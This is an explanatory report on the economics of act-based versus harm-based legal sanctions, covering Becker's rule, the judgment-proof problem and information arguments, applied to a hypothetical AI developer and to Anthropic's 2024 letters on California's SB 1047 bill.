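# Penalising Risky Acts or Resulting Harm: The Economics of Deterrence and Its Application to AI Developers

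## The two kinds of sanction and when they deter equally

The economics of deterrence studies how the threat of legal penalties changes what people and firms do. On this view, someone considering a dangerous act compares the gain from it with the expected penalty, and goes ahead if the gain is larger. Much of the literature concerns how large penalties should be and how much the state should spend on catching violators. The state can also choose when to penalise. It can fine a hotel for operating without sprinklers, or make it pay only if a fire injures guests.

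The fine for missing sprinklers is an *act-based sanction*, a penalty for a dangerous act whether or not harm follows. Making the hotel pay after the fire is a *harm-based sanction*, a penalty or damages award that applies only if harm occurs. Obidzinski (2016), in *Act-Based Sanctions*, observes that the distinction matters only when harm is uncertain. If an act always causes harm, both sanctions penalise the same conduct. Fires and chemical spills are uncertain harms, as are the large accidents that people fear from advanced AI, where a developer could make a reckless decision without causing harm.

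### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) classifies legal methods by when the state intervenes. The state can intervene before anyone acts, usually by making the act impossible, as when a fence keeps polluters out of a reservoir or a regulator refuses a nuclear plant permission to operate. It can penalise an act after it is committed, whether or not harm results, as with the hotel's fine or the punishment of a person who shoots at someone and misses. Or it can intervene only after harm occurs, as with a fine for each toxic spill or tort law, under which accident victims sue for damages.

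Most bodies of law intervene at more than one of these moments. A city may forbid a restaurant to open until it passes a safety inspection, and later penalise the same restaurant for failing to mark its exits. Criminal law punishes attempted murder as a dangerous act, and adds to the punishment when the victim dies. Shavell concedes that the boundaries between these moments also depend on how finely one divides behaviour. Arresting someone for waving a gun, for example, is a penalty for waving it but also a way to prevent a shooting.

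Prevention leaves a party no choice to weigh, so only the two kinds of sanction, those for risky acts and those for resulting harm, deter in the strict sense. Public authorities seem to use act-based sanctions more often. *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives safety, environmental and many financial regulations as the typical cases of act-based sanctions.

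Jeremy Bentham argued in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that a punishment must make up in size what it lacks in certainty. According to Polinsky and Shavell's *Law, Public Enforcement of* (2008), economists then mostly left the subject alone until Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker stated the problem formally and asked how hard the state should try to catch offenders. Wittman's *Prior Regulation Versus Post Liability* (1977) framed the timing of sanctions as a choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. Shavell compared liability for harm with safety regulation in a 1984 article, and *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell 1993) extended the comparison to injunctions, criminal law and corrective taxes.

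### The decision to act

Five quantities carry most of the theory:

- *g*, the **gain** the party gets from the act. This can be money saved by not taking a precaution.
- *h*, the size of the **harm** if it happens.
- *q*, the **probability of harm**: the chance that a given act causes harm.
- *p*, the **probability of detection**: the chance that the authority finds a party who should pay and makes it pay.
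- *w*, the party's **assets**, which set a ceiling on what it can pay.

Multiplying *h* by *q* gives the *expected harm*, *qh*. An act with a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm has an expected harm of $100.

Someone may gain from a risky act whether or not it causes harm, or only if it does. A person who throws a rock to break a window gains nothing if it misses. A firm that dumps waste in a river saves the haulage cost even if the waste hurts no one. Safety shortcuts resemble dumping waste because the saving is certain and the harm is not. The conditions below all assume this kind of gain.

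The basic model assumes a *risk-neutral* party, which treats an uncertain sanction as equal to its average, so a 20% chance of a $500 fine is the same to it as a certain loss of $100. It commits the act if and only if its gain exceeds the expected sanction. For an act that always causes harm, this means *g* > *pf*, where *f* is the fine. A *risk-averse* party minds large losses more than in proportion to their size, so a 20% chance of a $1,000 fine deters it more than a 40% chance of a $500 fine, though both average $200. Risk neutrality is arguably a safer assumption for a large company with many shareholders than for a person facing ruin.

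Economists usually judge deterrence by adding up the gains from acts, then subtracting the harm and the cost of enforcement. This total leaves out fines because they only move money from one party to another. By this measure, an act is worth committing when its gain, *g*, exceeds its expected harm, *qh*, and a well-chosen sanction makes the party face the same comparison. If the expected sanction is too low, parties commit acts that do more harm than good. If it is too high, it discourages acts whose gain exceeds their expected harm, which is called *chilling*.

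Some economists object to counting a wrongdoer's gain as a benefit. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, acknowledge the objection but argue that accepting it would leave the structure of the problem the same. If the gains from some kind of conduct did not count, society would want to deter more of it, perhaps all of it, and so would want higher penalties and more effort at detection. The objection is weaker for a safety shortcut, because the money and time saved are real resources.

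### Becker's rule

*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the textbook case. An act always causes $1,000 of harm, and the authority detects one violator in four. If the fine equals the harm, a violator expects to lose only $250, so someone who gains $300 from the act will go ahead and cost other people $1,000.

To restore the right comparison, the expected fine has to equal the harm: *pf* = *h*. Dividing both sides by *p* gives

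*f* = *h*/*p*

which in this case is $1,000 divided by 0.25, or $4,000. One can check that nothing else does as well by moving the fine a little. At $3,600 the expected fine falls to $900, and the people this newly lets in gain between $900 and $1,000 while doing $1,000 of harm each. At $4,400 the expected fine rises to $1,100, which keeps out people whose gain would have outweighed the harm. Either change makes society poorer.

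This report calls the formula Becker's rule, though Polinsky and Shavell trace it to Bentham and credit Becker with emphasising it. Becker's essay gives a more general form, in which the money value of the penalty should equal the extra harm caused by one more offence plus the extra cost of catching and convicting the offender. Polinsky and Shavell similarly add the cost of imposing the fine. If that costs the state $500 each time, the best fine in the textbook case rises from $4,000 to $4,500. Becker also noticed that a risk-neutral offender responds only to the product *pf*, so the state could save money by catching few people and fining them very heavily.

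Applying the rule requires knowing *p*, which can be difficult to estimate. Shavell notes that to work out the chance of catching a restaurant with an unsafe kitchen, an authority would have to consider how often inspectors visit, whether employees would report the problem and whether customers would notice. He also expects resistance on grounds of fairness, because many people would think a fine of $10 or $20 about right for littering, even if the small chance of catching a litterer called for $200.

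### Rare harm and rare detection

Both *q* and *p* can be small, and it is easy to run them together. They need different corrections.

In another example from Polinsky and Shavell, a firm stores toxic chemicals in a substandard tank. The tank has a 10% chance of rupturing, and a rupture would do $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $1 million. If the authority always catches the firm after a spill, the right harm-based fine is $10 million. The fine needs no multiplier to make up for the 90% chance that the firm pays nothing, because the low chance of a rupture reduces the expected fine and the expected harm in the same proportion.

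Multiplying the fine by ten because the firm pays only 10% of the time would chill a lot of worthwhile activity. The fine would be $100 million, so the firm would expect to lose $10 million for creating a $1 million risk. It would give up the tank even if doing so cost it $8 million.

The multiplier is needed when spills are rarely traced. If the authority traces only a quarter of them, the damage is the same but the firm's expected payment falls by three quarters. The fine for a traced spill should therefore be multiplied by four, to $40 million.

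For an act-based sanction the probability of harm enters as a discount, because the firm pays whether or not the tank ruptures. The right fine is *qh* if the authority always detects the act and *qh*/*p* if it does not. Applying both corrections to the tank gives four fines:

| | Authority catches every violator | Authority catches one in four |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for using the tank | $1 million | $4 million |
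| Fine for a spill | $10 million | $40 million |

In every cell the firm faces an expected sanction of $1 million when it chooses the tank. For example, it has a 2.5% chance (10% × 25%) of paying the $40 million fine, and 2.5% of $40 million is $1 million.

The table simplifies by using the same *p* for acts and for harms. When the two probabilities differ, each fine needs its own multiplier. An inspector may find it easier to check whether an oil shipper maintains its tanks than to discover which vessel leaked into the ocean. The reverse tends to be true of cars, because the police can easily find a driver who has crashed, while most speeding drivers escape notice.

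### The equivalence result

The table shows the central result of the basic theory, which is that a fine of *h* on harm and a fine of *qh* on the act deter exactly the same acts. The fine on harm costs the party *h* with probability *q*, an average of *qh*, while the fine on the act costs *qh* for certain. Under either fine, the party therefore compares its gain from the act with *qh*. An owner who saves $800,000 by using the substandard tank will give it up under either fine, and an owner who saves $1.5 million will keep it.

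The two kinds of sanction differ in who pays. In the simple model in *The Scope of Punishment* (Garoupa and Obidzinski, 2006), act-based sanctions are smaller and fall on more people. Suppose 1,000 firms each save more than $1 million by using the cheap tank, and so keep using it. Under a fine on the act, all 1,000 pay $1 million each, whereas under a fine on spills, about 100 of them pay $10 million each. The state collects about $1 billion either way.

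The two fines deter equally only under assumptions that are often false. The party must be risk-neutral, since a risk-averse owner would fear a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million more than a certain loss of $1 million, and it must have enough assets to pay the larger fine. It must also agree with the authority about *q*, because an act-based fine is set using the authority's estimate, while a party facing a harm-based fine relies on its own. If the authority puts the chance of a rupture at 10% and the owner puts it at 1%, the fine on the tank still costs $1 million, but the owner values the expected fine for a spill at only $100,000. Whether that difference counts for or against the harm-based fine depends on who has the better estimate. Obidzinski adds that the result can also fail when offenders can spend money on avoiding punishment, or when punishing them is costly.

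### Four rules and what each requires an authority to know

Cutting across the choice of trigger is another choice. *Strict* sanctions apply to every harmful or risky act. *Fault-based* sanctions apply only to acts whose expected harm exceeds their benefit. Shavell combines the two choices into four rules. Assuming certain detection, they work as follows:

| Rule | Who pays | Amount | What the authority must know |
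|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, on harm | Anyone whose act causes harm | *h* | The harm, which it can observe |
| Fault-based, on harm | Anyone whose act causes harm, if *qh* exceeded *g* | *h* | The harm, *q* and *g* |
| Strict, on acts | Anyone who commits the act | *qh* | *q*, and *h* even if no harm has occurred |
| Fault-based, on acts | Anyone who commits the act, if *qh* exceeds *g* | *qh* | *q*, *g*, and *h* even if no harm has occurred |

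In principle, all four rules lead to the same choices about a given act. Suppose an act has an expected harm of $100. Under any of the rules, a party that would gain $60 from the act would not go ahead, and a party that would gain $140 would. The party that goes ahead pays for the risk or the harm under the strict rules, but pays nothing under the fault-based rules.

Strict liability for harm is by far the easiest rule to administer. The authority waits for harm to occur, measures it and charges the injurer for it, without ever estimating a probability. Much of the argument that harm-based sanctions require less information applies specifically to strict liability. If liability depends on fault, the authority needs to know *q* and *g* whether it sanctions the act or the harm, and the remaining advantage of waiting is that it can see how large the harm was.

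One reason to accept the heavier burden of judging fault is that setting the fine too high does less damage. A strict fine set above the harm discourages useful acts, whereas a fault-based fine can be far too high without doing so, because a party that meets the standard owes nothing. Polinsky and Shavell give a version of the $1,000 case in which a $700 precaution would have prevented the harm. If one violator in four is caught, any fine above $2,800 gives the party reason to take the precaution, so $4,000 and $40,000 would work equally well. This depends on the authority judging fault correctly. If it sometimes penalises parties that did nothing wrong, they may spend too much on precautions to protect themselves.

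Fault-based rules also have a drawback that the single-act model leaves out. A driver who always drives carefully pays nothing under a fault-based rule, and so has no reason to consider the risk that each extra mile carries even with good driving. The same holds for a firm deciding how much to produce. Strict rules make people pay for that remaining risk, so they influence how much of a dangerous activity people do as well as how carefully they do it.

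Shavell shows that a sanction equal to the wrongdoer's gain can fail to deter if the court underestimates that gain even slightly. Suppose an act gains the party $1,000 and does $1,000,000 of harm. If the court estimates the gain at $950 and sets the sanction there, the party still keeps $50 and goes ahead, however large the harm. A sanction based on the harm would deter the party even if the court had misjudged the harm badly.

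### A hypothetical AI developer

The same arithmetic applies to a hypothetical AI company that can skip a safety step before releasing a new system. Skipping the step gains the company $300 million and carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The company has $100 billion in assets and $40 billion in yearly revenue.

The expected harm is $1 trillion divided by 1,000, or $1 billion. Skipping the step gains the company $300 million, so society loses $700 million on average, even though nobody would see anything go wrong 999 times out of 1,000. Suppose that the authority always detects a violation and that the company agrees about the risk. An act-based fine of $1 billion would exceed the company's gain. A harm-based sanction of $1 trillion, imposed with a probability of 1 in 1,000, would also cost the company $1 billion on average. Either sanction would deter the company if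 it could pay any sum, but $1 trillion is ten times everything it owns.

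## The case for waiting until harm occurs

Many parties, unlike the example developer, can pay for the harm they might cause, and there are good reasons to penalise them only if harm occurs. The main reason is that people usually know more than the state about the risks they run.

### What the party knows about its own risks

Shavell gives the example of someone who leaves a live wire exposed. The danger depends on how likely anyone is to step on the wire, which the state may not know. Under strict liability for harm, the state can leave that judgement to the person responsible for the wire.

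This matters most when acts that look the same carry different risks. In the earlier example of substandard chemical tanks, half might have a 2% chance of rupturing and half an 18% chance. Each owner knows which kind it has, but the state knows only the average, 10%. A rupture does $10 million of harm, so the state can fine every owner $1 million for using such a tank or fine an owner $10 million if its tank ruptures.

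| | Owner of a safer tank | Owner of a more dangerous tank |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a rupture | 2% | 18% |
| Expected harm | $200,000 | $1.8 million |
| Owner's gain from the tank | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Best outcome for society | Keeps the tank | Gives it up |
| With a $1 million fine for using the tank | Gives it up | Keeps the tank |
| With a $10 million fine for a spill | Keeps the tank | Gives it up |

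The act-based fine leads both owners to the wrong choice, and each mistake costs society $300,000. Under the harm-based fine, both owners choose correctly, even though the state never learns which tank is which. The state could inspect every tank and set a separate fine for each, but it would be paying for information the owners already have.

Sometimes the owner does not know the risk either, but could find out. Suppose an owner gains $800,000 from its tank and cannot tell which kind it has. If the state fines spills, the owner expects to pay $1 million in fines and gives up the tank. An inspection would have a 50% chance of showing that the tank is one of the safer ones, in which case the owner could keep it and come out $600,000 ahead after the expected fine. The inspection is therefore worth up to $300,000 to the owner. If the state instead charges a flat $1 million for using the tank,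 the owner gives it up whatever an inspection shows, and so has no reason to pay for one.

Harm-based sanctions also affect conduct that regulators find too detailed to judge. Shavell observes that fire regulations cover features such as sprinklers and marked exits, whose costs and benefits the state can compare with some confidence, but do not normally cover how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. A hotel that must pay for injuries from a fire has to consider how much wood it stores as well.

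This argument assumes that the party has better information than the state, and Shavell accepts that it reverses when the state knows more. If the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not, the threat of a penalty for causing cancer will not change what they do. The state could tell them, but that may be costly or impossible.

### When the state and the party disagree

Formal models give the information argument less support than one might expect. *The structure of fines in the light of political competition* (Langlais and Obidzinski, 2014) sets out the basic model with two estimates of the probability of harm, *q*₁ for the authority and *q*₂ for the people who might commit the act. The authority wants people to go ahead only if their gain exceeds *q*₁*h*, its estimate of the expected harm.

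With a fine on the act, a party compares its gain with *pf*, so the authority sets the fine at

*f* = *q*₁*h*/*p*

With a fine on harm, the party multiplies the fine by its own estimate as well, and compares its gain with *q*₂*pf*. The authority can allow for this by setting the fine at

*f* = (*q*₁/*q*₂) × *h*/*p*

The two fines then deter the same acts, even though the authority and the party disagree about the risk. In the earlier case, the authority put the chance of a rupture at 10% and the owner put it at 1%. The authority would multiply the $10 million fine by ten, to $100 million. To the owner, a 1% chance of losing $100 million is the same as a certain loss of $1 million.

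Langlais and Obidzinski contrast this result with the informal textbook argument, which ties the timing of sanctions to the quality of the state's information. The two can be reconciled. The adjusted fine makes everyone behave as if the authority's estimate were correct, which is desirable only if the estimate is correct. It also requires the authority to know what the party believes. If the authority thinks the party has the better estimate, it should leave the harm-based fine at *h*/*p* and let the party act on its own estimate. The textbook argument concerns this case, in which no act-based fine can achieve the same result without the party's information.

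### Fewer cases

When *q* is small, most dangerous acts cause no harm, and a state that waits for harm can ignore them. Shavell gives the examples of uncleared icy pavements and the millions of instances of bad driving each day. He suggests that if courts had to deal with all such behaviour, they would plausibly hear at least a thousand times as many cases as tort law brings them now. He admits that much of this part of his analysis is conjecture. He also thinks the extra cases would be harder to decide, because it is harder to tell whether behaviour was dangerous when it caused no harm.

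In the earlier tank example, 1,000 firms pay if the state fines the act, and about 100 pay if it fines spills. If each case costs the state $200,000 to bring, fining spills instead of the act cuts the total from $200 million to roughly $20 million.

The saving applies only to costs that arise once per case, such as a trial. Some costs grow with the size of the penalty, and harm-based penalties have to be larger. A hundred ten-year prison terms require as many total years of imprisonment as a thousand one-year terms.

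Wittman's 1977 article distinguishes between monitoring inputs, such as how fast people drive, and monitoring outputs, such as crashes. Penalising outputs leaves people free to choose how to reduce the harm. A driver who must pay for crashes can slow down, concentrate more or stay at home when the roads are icy, while a speed limit affects only speed. Either inputs or outputs can cost the state less to monitor, as in the examples of the oil shipper's tanks and the speeding drivers.

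Victims help to make harm easier to monitor. Someone hit by a car or injured by an object falling from a crane can usually find out who was responsible. Because the law lets victims keep the damages, they have a reason to come forward and testify. Shavell asks how often they would report accidents if the money went to the state. Wittman considered a drawback of compensation, which is that a person who expects to be fully compensated for an injury has less reason to avoid it.

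The argument that waiting for harm saves on enforcement costs is weaker for advanced AI than for driving. Only a few companies can afford to train the most expensive models, so a regulator would not have to watch millions of people. Its main expense would be hiring people who could tell whether a company's safety decisions were reasonable.

### Care after the act

Once a party has committed an act, nothing it does afterwards will reduce an act-based fine. Suppose the owner of a tank with a 10% chance of rupturing has already paid a $1 million fine for using it. For $200,000, the owner could build a wall that would limit the harm from a rupture to $4 million instead of $10 million. The wall would reduce the expected harm by 10% of $6 million, or $600,000, so it is well worth building. But the owner would gain nothing from it, because the fine would stay the same. If the owner instead had to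 pay for the harm from a spill, the wall would reduce its expected payment by $600,000, so the owner would build it.

The state could fix this by adding a separate fine for having no wall, but it would need to know that walls are worthwhile and keep adding fines as better precautions appear. A harm-based sanction encourages any precaution the owner can think of. However, it also gives the owner more reason to hide a spill than if the owner had already been fined for the tank.

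Software developers can take care later in many ways, since a company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor its use, correct faults or withdraw it. Suppose the example developer has skipped its safety step but can spend $100 million on monitoring to halve the remaining risk, reducing the expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million. A developer able to pay the full $1 trillion would save $500 million in expected sanctions, so it would buy the monitoring. A developer with assets of $100 billion would save only $50 million, so it would not buy it.

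### Garoupa and Obidzinski's model

Garoupa and Obidzinski combine these considerations in a model of a public authority choosing between the two regimes. Under their act-based regime, someone who shoots and misses receives the same punishment as someone who hits. The two regimes deter equally in the basic case, so any reason to prefer one must come from relaxing an assumption.

They find that harm-based sanctions do better under six conditions:

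1. It is important to acquire information about the act.
2. It is worth taking steps to avoid the harm.
3. Being judgment-proof is not a very significant problem.
4. Punishment is especially costly.
5. Changing the law is expensive or difficult to negotiate.
6. Potential offenders are, on average, better informed than the government about the losses to society.

The tank examples illustrate most of these conditions, but the one about changing the law is new. An act-based law must identify the conduct it prohibits, so it goes out of date when people find new ways to cause the same harm, while a law that penalises the harm itself can stay as it is. This gives harm-based sanctions an advantage in fields where technology changes faster than legislation.

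The last condition requires only that offenders judge the risk well on average. But if their errors vary widely, those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead, and they may be the people the state most wants to stop.

The model assumes that detecting an act costs the same as detecting a harm. Garoupa and Obidzinski acknowledge that making harm cheaper to detect would favour harm-based sanctions. Suppose it costs $50,000 to find out whether a firm uses a substandard tank, and the same to trace a spill. Checking 1,000 firms costs $50 million and tracing 100 spills costs $5 million, so waiting is cheaper. If chemicals from many sites end up in the same river and each spill costs $1 million to trace, tracing costs $100 million and checking the tanks is cheaper.

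Garoupa and Obidzinski also take the probability of detection as given. If the authority could choose it, Becker's argument for very high fines and little enforcement would apply under both regimes, and the regimes would differ in how hard the authority should look for offenders. The model also leaves out victims' precautions and treats the act as a yes-or-no choice. A yes-or-no choice fits the decision to release an AI system better than the many smaller decisions about training and testing that come before it.

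### Anthropic's argument about SB 1047

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote to the chair of the California Assembly's appropriations committee about SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The letter (Anthropic, 2024) is probably the fullest statement of the case for applying harm-based sanctions to AI.

Under the bill, developers that spent more than $100 million training a model would have had to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing the model and guarding against catastrophes. The state could have sued over an inadequate protocol before any harm occurred. Anthropic called this "pre-harm enforcement" and said it would support the bill if legislators removed most of that enforcement. It wanted them to rely instead on deterrence, by which it meant holding companies responsible for actual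 catastrophes. Economists would say that both approaches deter, since a company that expects a fine for a bad protocol has a reason to write a better one.

Anthropic's main argument was that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, so companies needed room to experiment. It had written its own policy for managing catastrophic risks less than a year earlier, after months of work by senior staff including its chief executive, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It also warned that detailed rules might lock the industry into poor practices. These arguments rely on the model's condition that acquiring information is important, and on the difficulty of changing the law.

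Anthropic also saw a substantial risk that the state would "simply be wrong" about how to prevent a catastrophe. The bill would have created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, whose officials would have lacked first-hand experience of building frontier models. Developers had specialised knowledge of their own systems and could adjust more quickly than a regulator. They were in the position of the person in Shavell's example who knows where the live wire is. Not creating the agency would also have saved administrative costs, though Anthropic worried more about the agency's discretion than its budget. Anthropic's letter did not include the argument about later care, which arguably applies to AI as well as any of the others.

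Anthropic also saw an advantage in letting honest sceptics decide, at their own peril, not to guard against risks they did not believe in. But in the model, a sanction may fail to deter a developer that underestimates the risk, and other people would bear most of the danger. Suppose the example developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000. Even if it could pay $1 trillion, it would value the expected sanction at only $100 million and skip the safety step to gain $300 million.

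Anthropic proposed a fault-based rule rather than strict liability. After a catastrophe (mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage), a court would consider the quality of the company's protocol in deciding whether it had taken "reasonable care". In Shavell's scheme, such a rule still requires someone to judge *q* and *g*, so the proposal would have moved that difficult judgement from a regulator to a court. The court would at least know how large the harm was, and could draw on what the industry had learned by then.

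Anthropic would have kept pre-harm enforcement for three things:

- failing to develop, publish or implement a protocol, with its content left to the company
- making materially false statements about the protocol
- imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety.

The first two fit the theory well, because the state can penalise them without estimating *q*. It only has to compare what a company did with what the company had published. The state does have to judge the danger of an imminent risk, but the danger would presumably be easier to see by then.

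### Replies to the letter

Critics at the time objected that the changes would remove the bill's main means of preventing a catastrophe, leaving the law to seek a remedy for harm that might be irreparable. Some of them conceded that the powers being removed could impose unjustified costs, and that it was very unclear how well the state would use them.

One critic considered a developer with $5 billion. It could pay for a $1 billion catastrophe, so liability would give it the right incentive, but it could not pay for a $400 billion one. The critic thought that several disasters of around $1 billion might teach developers to be careful if they came well before anything much larger, but that liability would come too late if the first disaster was enormous. Another critic suggested making developers insure against very large losses, which would help only if insurers could price the risk accurately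 and adjust premiums to each company's safety practices.

Others doubted that courts would do better than the proposed agency. Industry or politicians might find a court harder to influence, but its judges would almost certainly not be experts in AI. One critic objected to Anthropic's request for less exacting rules on describing safety tests. If a company needed a great deal of extra work to write down a precise and repeatable procedure, the critic doubted that it could carry the procedure out reliably.

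The most awkward objection for Anthropic was that its own letter expected AI systems capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, while new agencies take years to hire staff and learn their work. A state that waited for best practice to settle might have no competent regulator when it needed one. This weakens the argument that the state knows too little to regulate before harm occurs, because what it knows depends partly on whether it has started to learn.

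Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments but left out many others. The amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division and narrowed pre-harm enforcement. On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sent Newsom a second letter, which judged that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). The company still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, and that another agency could set binding requirements for auditors.

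In its August letter, Anthropic also conceded that under transparency rules alone, a company with a very weak safety plan would face little more than public disapproval. To strengthen the incentive, it suggested liability for catastrophes, private regulators or rules on insurance. It still thought AI companies were better placed than most to work out which precautions were effective, but it regarded this as temporary. It said detailed rules like those for aircraft and cars might make sense in as little as two or three years. Anthropic's position has since developed, and it published its own draft bill in 2026.

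## The case for penalising the act

The main argument for penalising dangerous acts is that some harms far exceed the assets of whoever causes them, while a penalty for the act can be small enough to pay. Anthropic's proposal relied on companies taking care because they would have to pay for a catastrophe, but a company cannot pay more than it owns.

### Parties that cannot pay for the harm

A party is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986) uses the term this way in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, although some people reserve it for those who own nothing. His definition includes a nightclub owner after a serious fire, and possibly even a large company whose drug turns out to have dangerous side effects.

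In one of his examples, a person has $30,000 and may have to pay $100,000 in damages after an accident. The person would lose the same $30,000 in an accident with damages of only $30,000, and so treats the two accidents alike. If the chance of the larger accident is 10%, the expected harm is $10,000, but the person expects to lose only $3,000 and other people bear the rest.

A judgment-proof party may therefore take up an activity that does more harm than good, and may also take too little care over it. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Liability may neither stop the company from building the plant nor make it train the operators properly.

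Fault-based liability can encourage more care than strict liability, because a careful party pays no damages. Suppose that better maintenance of the chemical tank costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a rupture from 10% to 6%. It is worth doing, because it reduces the expected harm by $400,000. Under strict liability, an owner with less than $10 million loses everything in a rupture, however well it maintained the tank. Maintenance makes that loss 4 percentage points less likely, which is worth $200,000 only to an owner with about $5 million or more. Under a fault-based rule, an owner that maintains its tank owes nothing even if the tank ruptures. Maintenance then removes the whole 10% chance of losing everything, which is worth $200,000 to an owner with $2 million.

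People who could not pay for all the harm they might cause also have less reason to insure against it. At a fair price, full cover for a 10% chance of $100,000 in damages costs $10,000. For someone with $30,000, $7,000 of that premium pays for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral party in this position never buys cover, and that a risk-averse one buys it only if it owns enough. The state can make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they cannot.

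### How much a party must have to lose

An act-based sanction can deter a party that has much less money than a harm-based sanction would require. Shavell illustrates this with an act that has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm and gives the person who commits it a $50 benefit. The expected harm is $100, which exceeds the benefit, so the act is not worth committing.

If the person pays only when harm occurs, the threat is a 10% chance of losing everything they own. That outweighs a benefit of $50 only if they own at least $500. If the state instead imposes a certain fine of $100 for the act, they need only $50, because losing $50 for certain already cancels the benefit. The table shows what happens to people with different amounts of money:

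| Assets | Expected loss if the person pays for harm | Loss if the state fines the act $100 | Which sanction deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $60 | $100 | Both |
| $200 | $20 | $100 | Only the fine for the act |
| $40 | $4 | $40 | Neither |

Liability deters the person with $600, even though they are judgment-proof because $600 would not cover harm of $1,000. It deters a judgment-proof person if the assets they could lose, weighted by the chance of harm, exceed their gain from the act. No fine will deter the person with $40. Shavell thinks prevention may be best for people like that, for example through a court order to stop.

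The same comparison works for any act. Write *p*ₕ for the chance that a party that causes harm has to pay, and *p*ₐ for the chance that the authority detects the act and penalises it. The strongest possible penalty takes all the party's assets, *w*. A harm-based sanction can deter the party only if

*q* × *p*ₕ × *w* > *g*

and an act-based sanction only if

*p*ₐ × *w* > *g*.

For a sanction to deter a party, the party's assets must be at least its gain divided by the probability that it is sanctioned. That is *g*/(*q* × *p*ₕ) for the harm-based sanction and *g*/*p*ₐ for the act-based one. The act-based sanction can therefore impose the larger expected penalty whenever *p*ₐ exceeds *q* × *p*ₕ. If an act causes harm one time in ten and victims can always identify who did it, the authority has to detect more than one act in ten. If the act causes harm one time in a thousand, detecting more than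 one in a thousand is enough.

Assets matter little when an act is very likely to cause harm, because *q* is then close to 1 and the two threats are almost the same size.

### The example developer

If skipping the safety step led to a catastrophe, the example developer would owe $1 trillion but could pay only the $100 billion it has. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $100 billion costs it $100 million on average. That is less than the $300 million it gains by skipping the step, so it skips the step.

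A company with $100 billion would need more than $300 billion to be deterred by liability, even if a court were certain to hold it responsible. If a court would hold it responsible only half the time, its expected loss halves to $50 million and it would need more than $600 billion. Larger awards would not help, because the company would still lose only $100 billion if it owed $10 trillion. Van den Bergh and Visscher (2008), in *Optimal Enforcement of Safety Law*, observe that punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, make the problem worse by pushing the bill further beyond what the injurer can pay.

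The company could afford the act-based fine of $1 billion, which is 1% of its assets or 2.5% of its annual revenue, so the fine would still deter it. If the authority detected the violation only half the time, Becker's rule would double the fine to $2 billion, keeping the expected fine at $1 billion.

As the chance of detection falls, the fine needed to deter the company approaches the most it can pay. At a 10% chance the fine is $10 billion, and at 1% it is the full $100 billion. Below 0.3%, even taking everything would not deter the company from skipping this step. In practice the chance of detection would need to be well above 1%, because it is hard to imagine a court taking even half of a company's assets over a skipped test when nothing had gone wrong.

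A smaller fine may be enough if a regulator is confident that the safety step is worth taking. As with the $700 precaution in the first section, the fine only has to exceed what the company saves by skipping the step, so a little over $300 million would be enough. If the regulator detects half of violations, the fine would have to be a little over $600 million. The regulator would not need to know whether a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion or $3 trillion.

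The law could also try to put more money at stake. Shavell considers extending liability to other parties that have assets and some control over the injurer, such as a parent company. If the example developer belonged to a company with $1 trillion, and courts could reach the parent's assets, liability would cost the group $1 billion on average and would deter it. But a firm can also keep money out of reach, for instance by paying its profits out to shareholders or putting its most dangerous work in a subsidiary that owns very little. *The Judgement Proof Opportunity* (van't Veld, 1997) therefore includes a firm's own financial decisions in its analysis.

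Another possibility is to let only rich companies operate. Shavell objects that this shuts out parties that could pay for the risk they create. He describes a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000, although an accident could cost several million. A rule that owners must have $2 million would exclude some who would gladly pay $100,000 to operate. Under an equivalent rule, the example developer would need hundreds of billions of dollars in assets, even though its expected losses are $1 billion.

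### Harm that is hard to trace or slow to appear

A fine for causing harm is more likely to exceed the offender's assets when the harm is hard to trace. In the tank example, the fine for a spill rises from $10 million to $40 million if the authority traces only one spill in four. An owner with $15 million could pay the first fine but not the second. The owner's expected loss is then only $375,000 (a 2.5% chance of losing $15 million), while the tank's expected harm is $1 million. A $1 million fine for using the tank would avoid this problem if inspectors can find the tank.

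Economists have sometimes treated injurers who escape identification and injurers who cannot pay as one problem. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating the two. The distinction matters in practice because a larger penalty can make up for a low chance of identifying the injurer, but it cannot make an insolvent injurer pay more.

Shavell suspects that both problems help explain why governments regulate safety in some fields instead of relying on lawsuits. A fire in a theatre can kill many people and cost far more than the owner has. An accident at a nuclear plant can do the same, and people who later develop cancer may be unable to show that the radiation caused it. Food poisoning is often hard to trace to the kitchen responsible. With AI, investigators might struggle to establish which company's model helped someone plan an attack.

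Delay has a similar effect. If harm appears twenty years after the act, the company may have closed or distributed its money to shareholders. A company with a 50% chance of still being solvent when the claims arrive expects to pay half of what it should. The managers who made the decision may also have retired, so a penalty on the company would not affect them much. An authority can fine the company for the act while it still has money and the same people run it.

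### Risk aversion and better information

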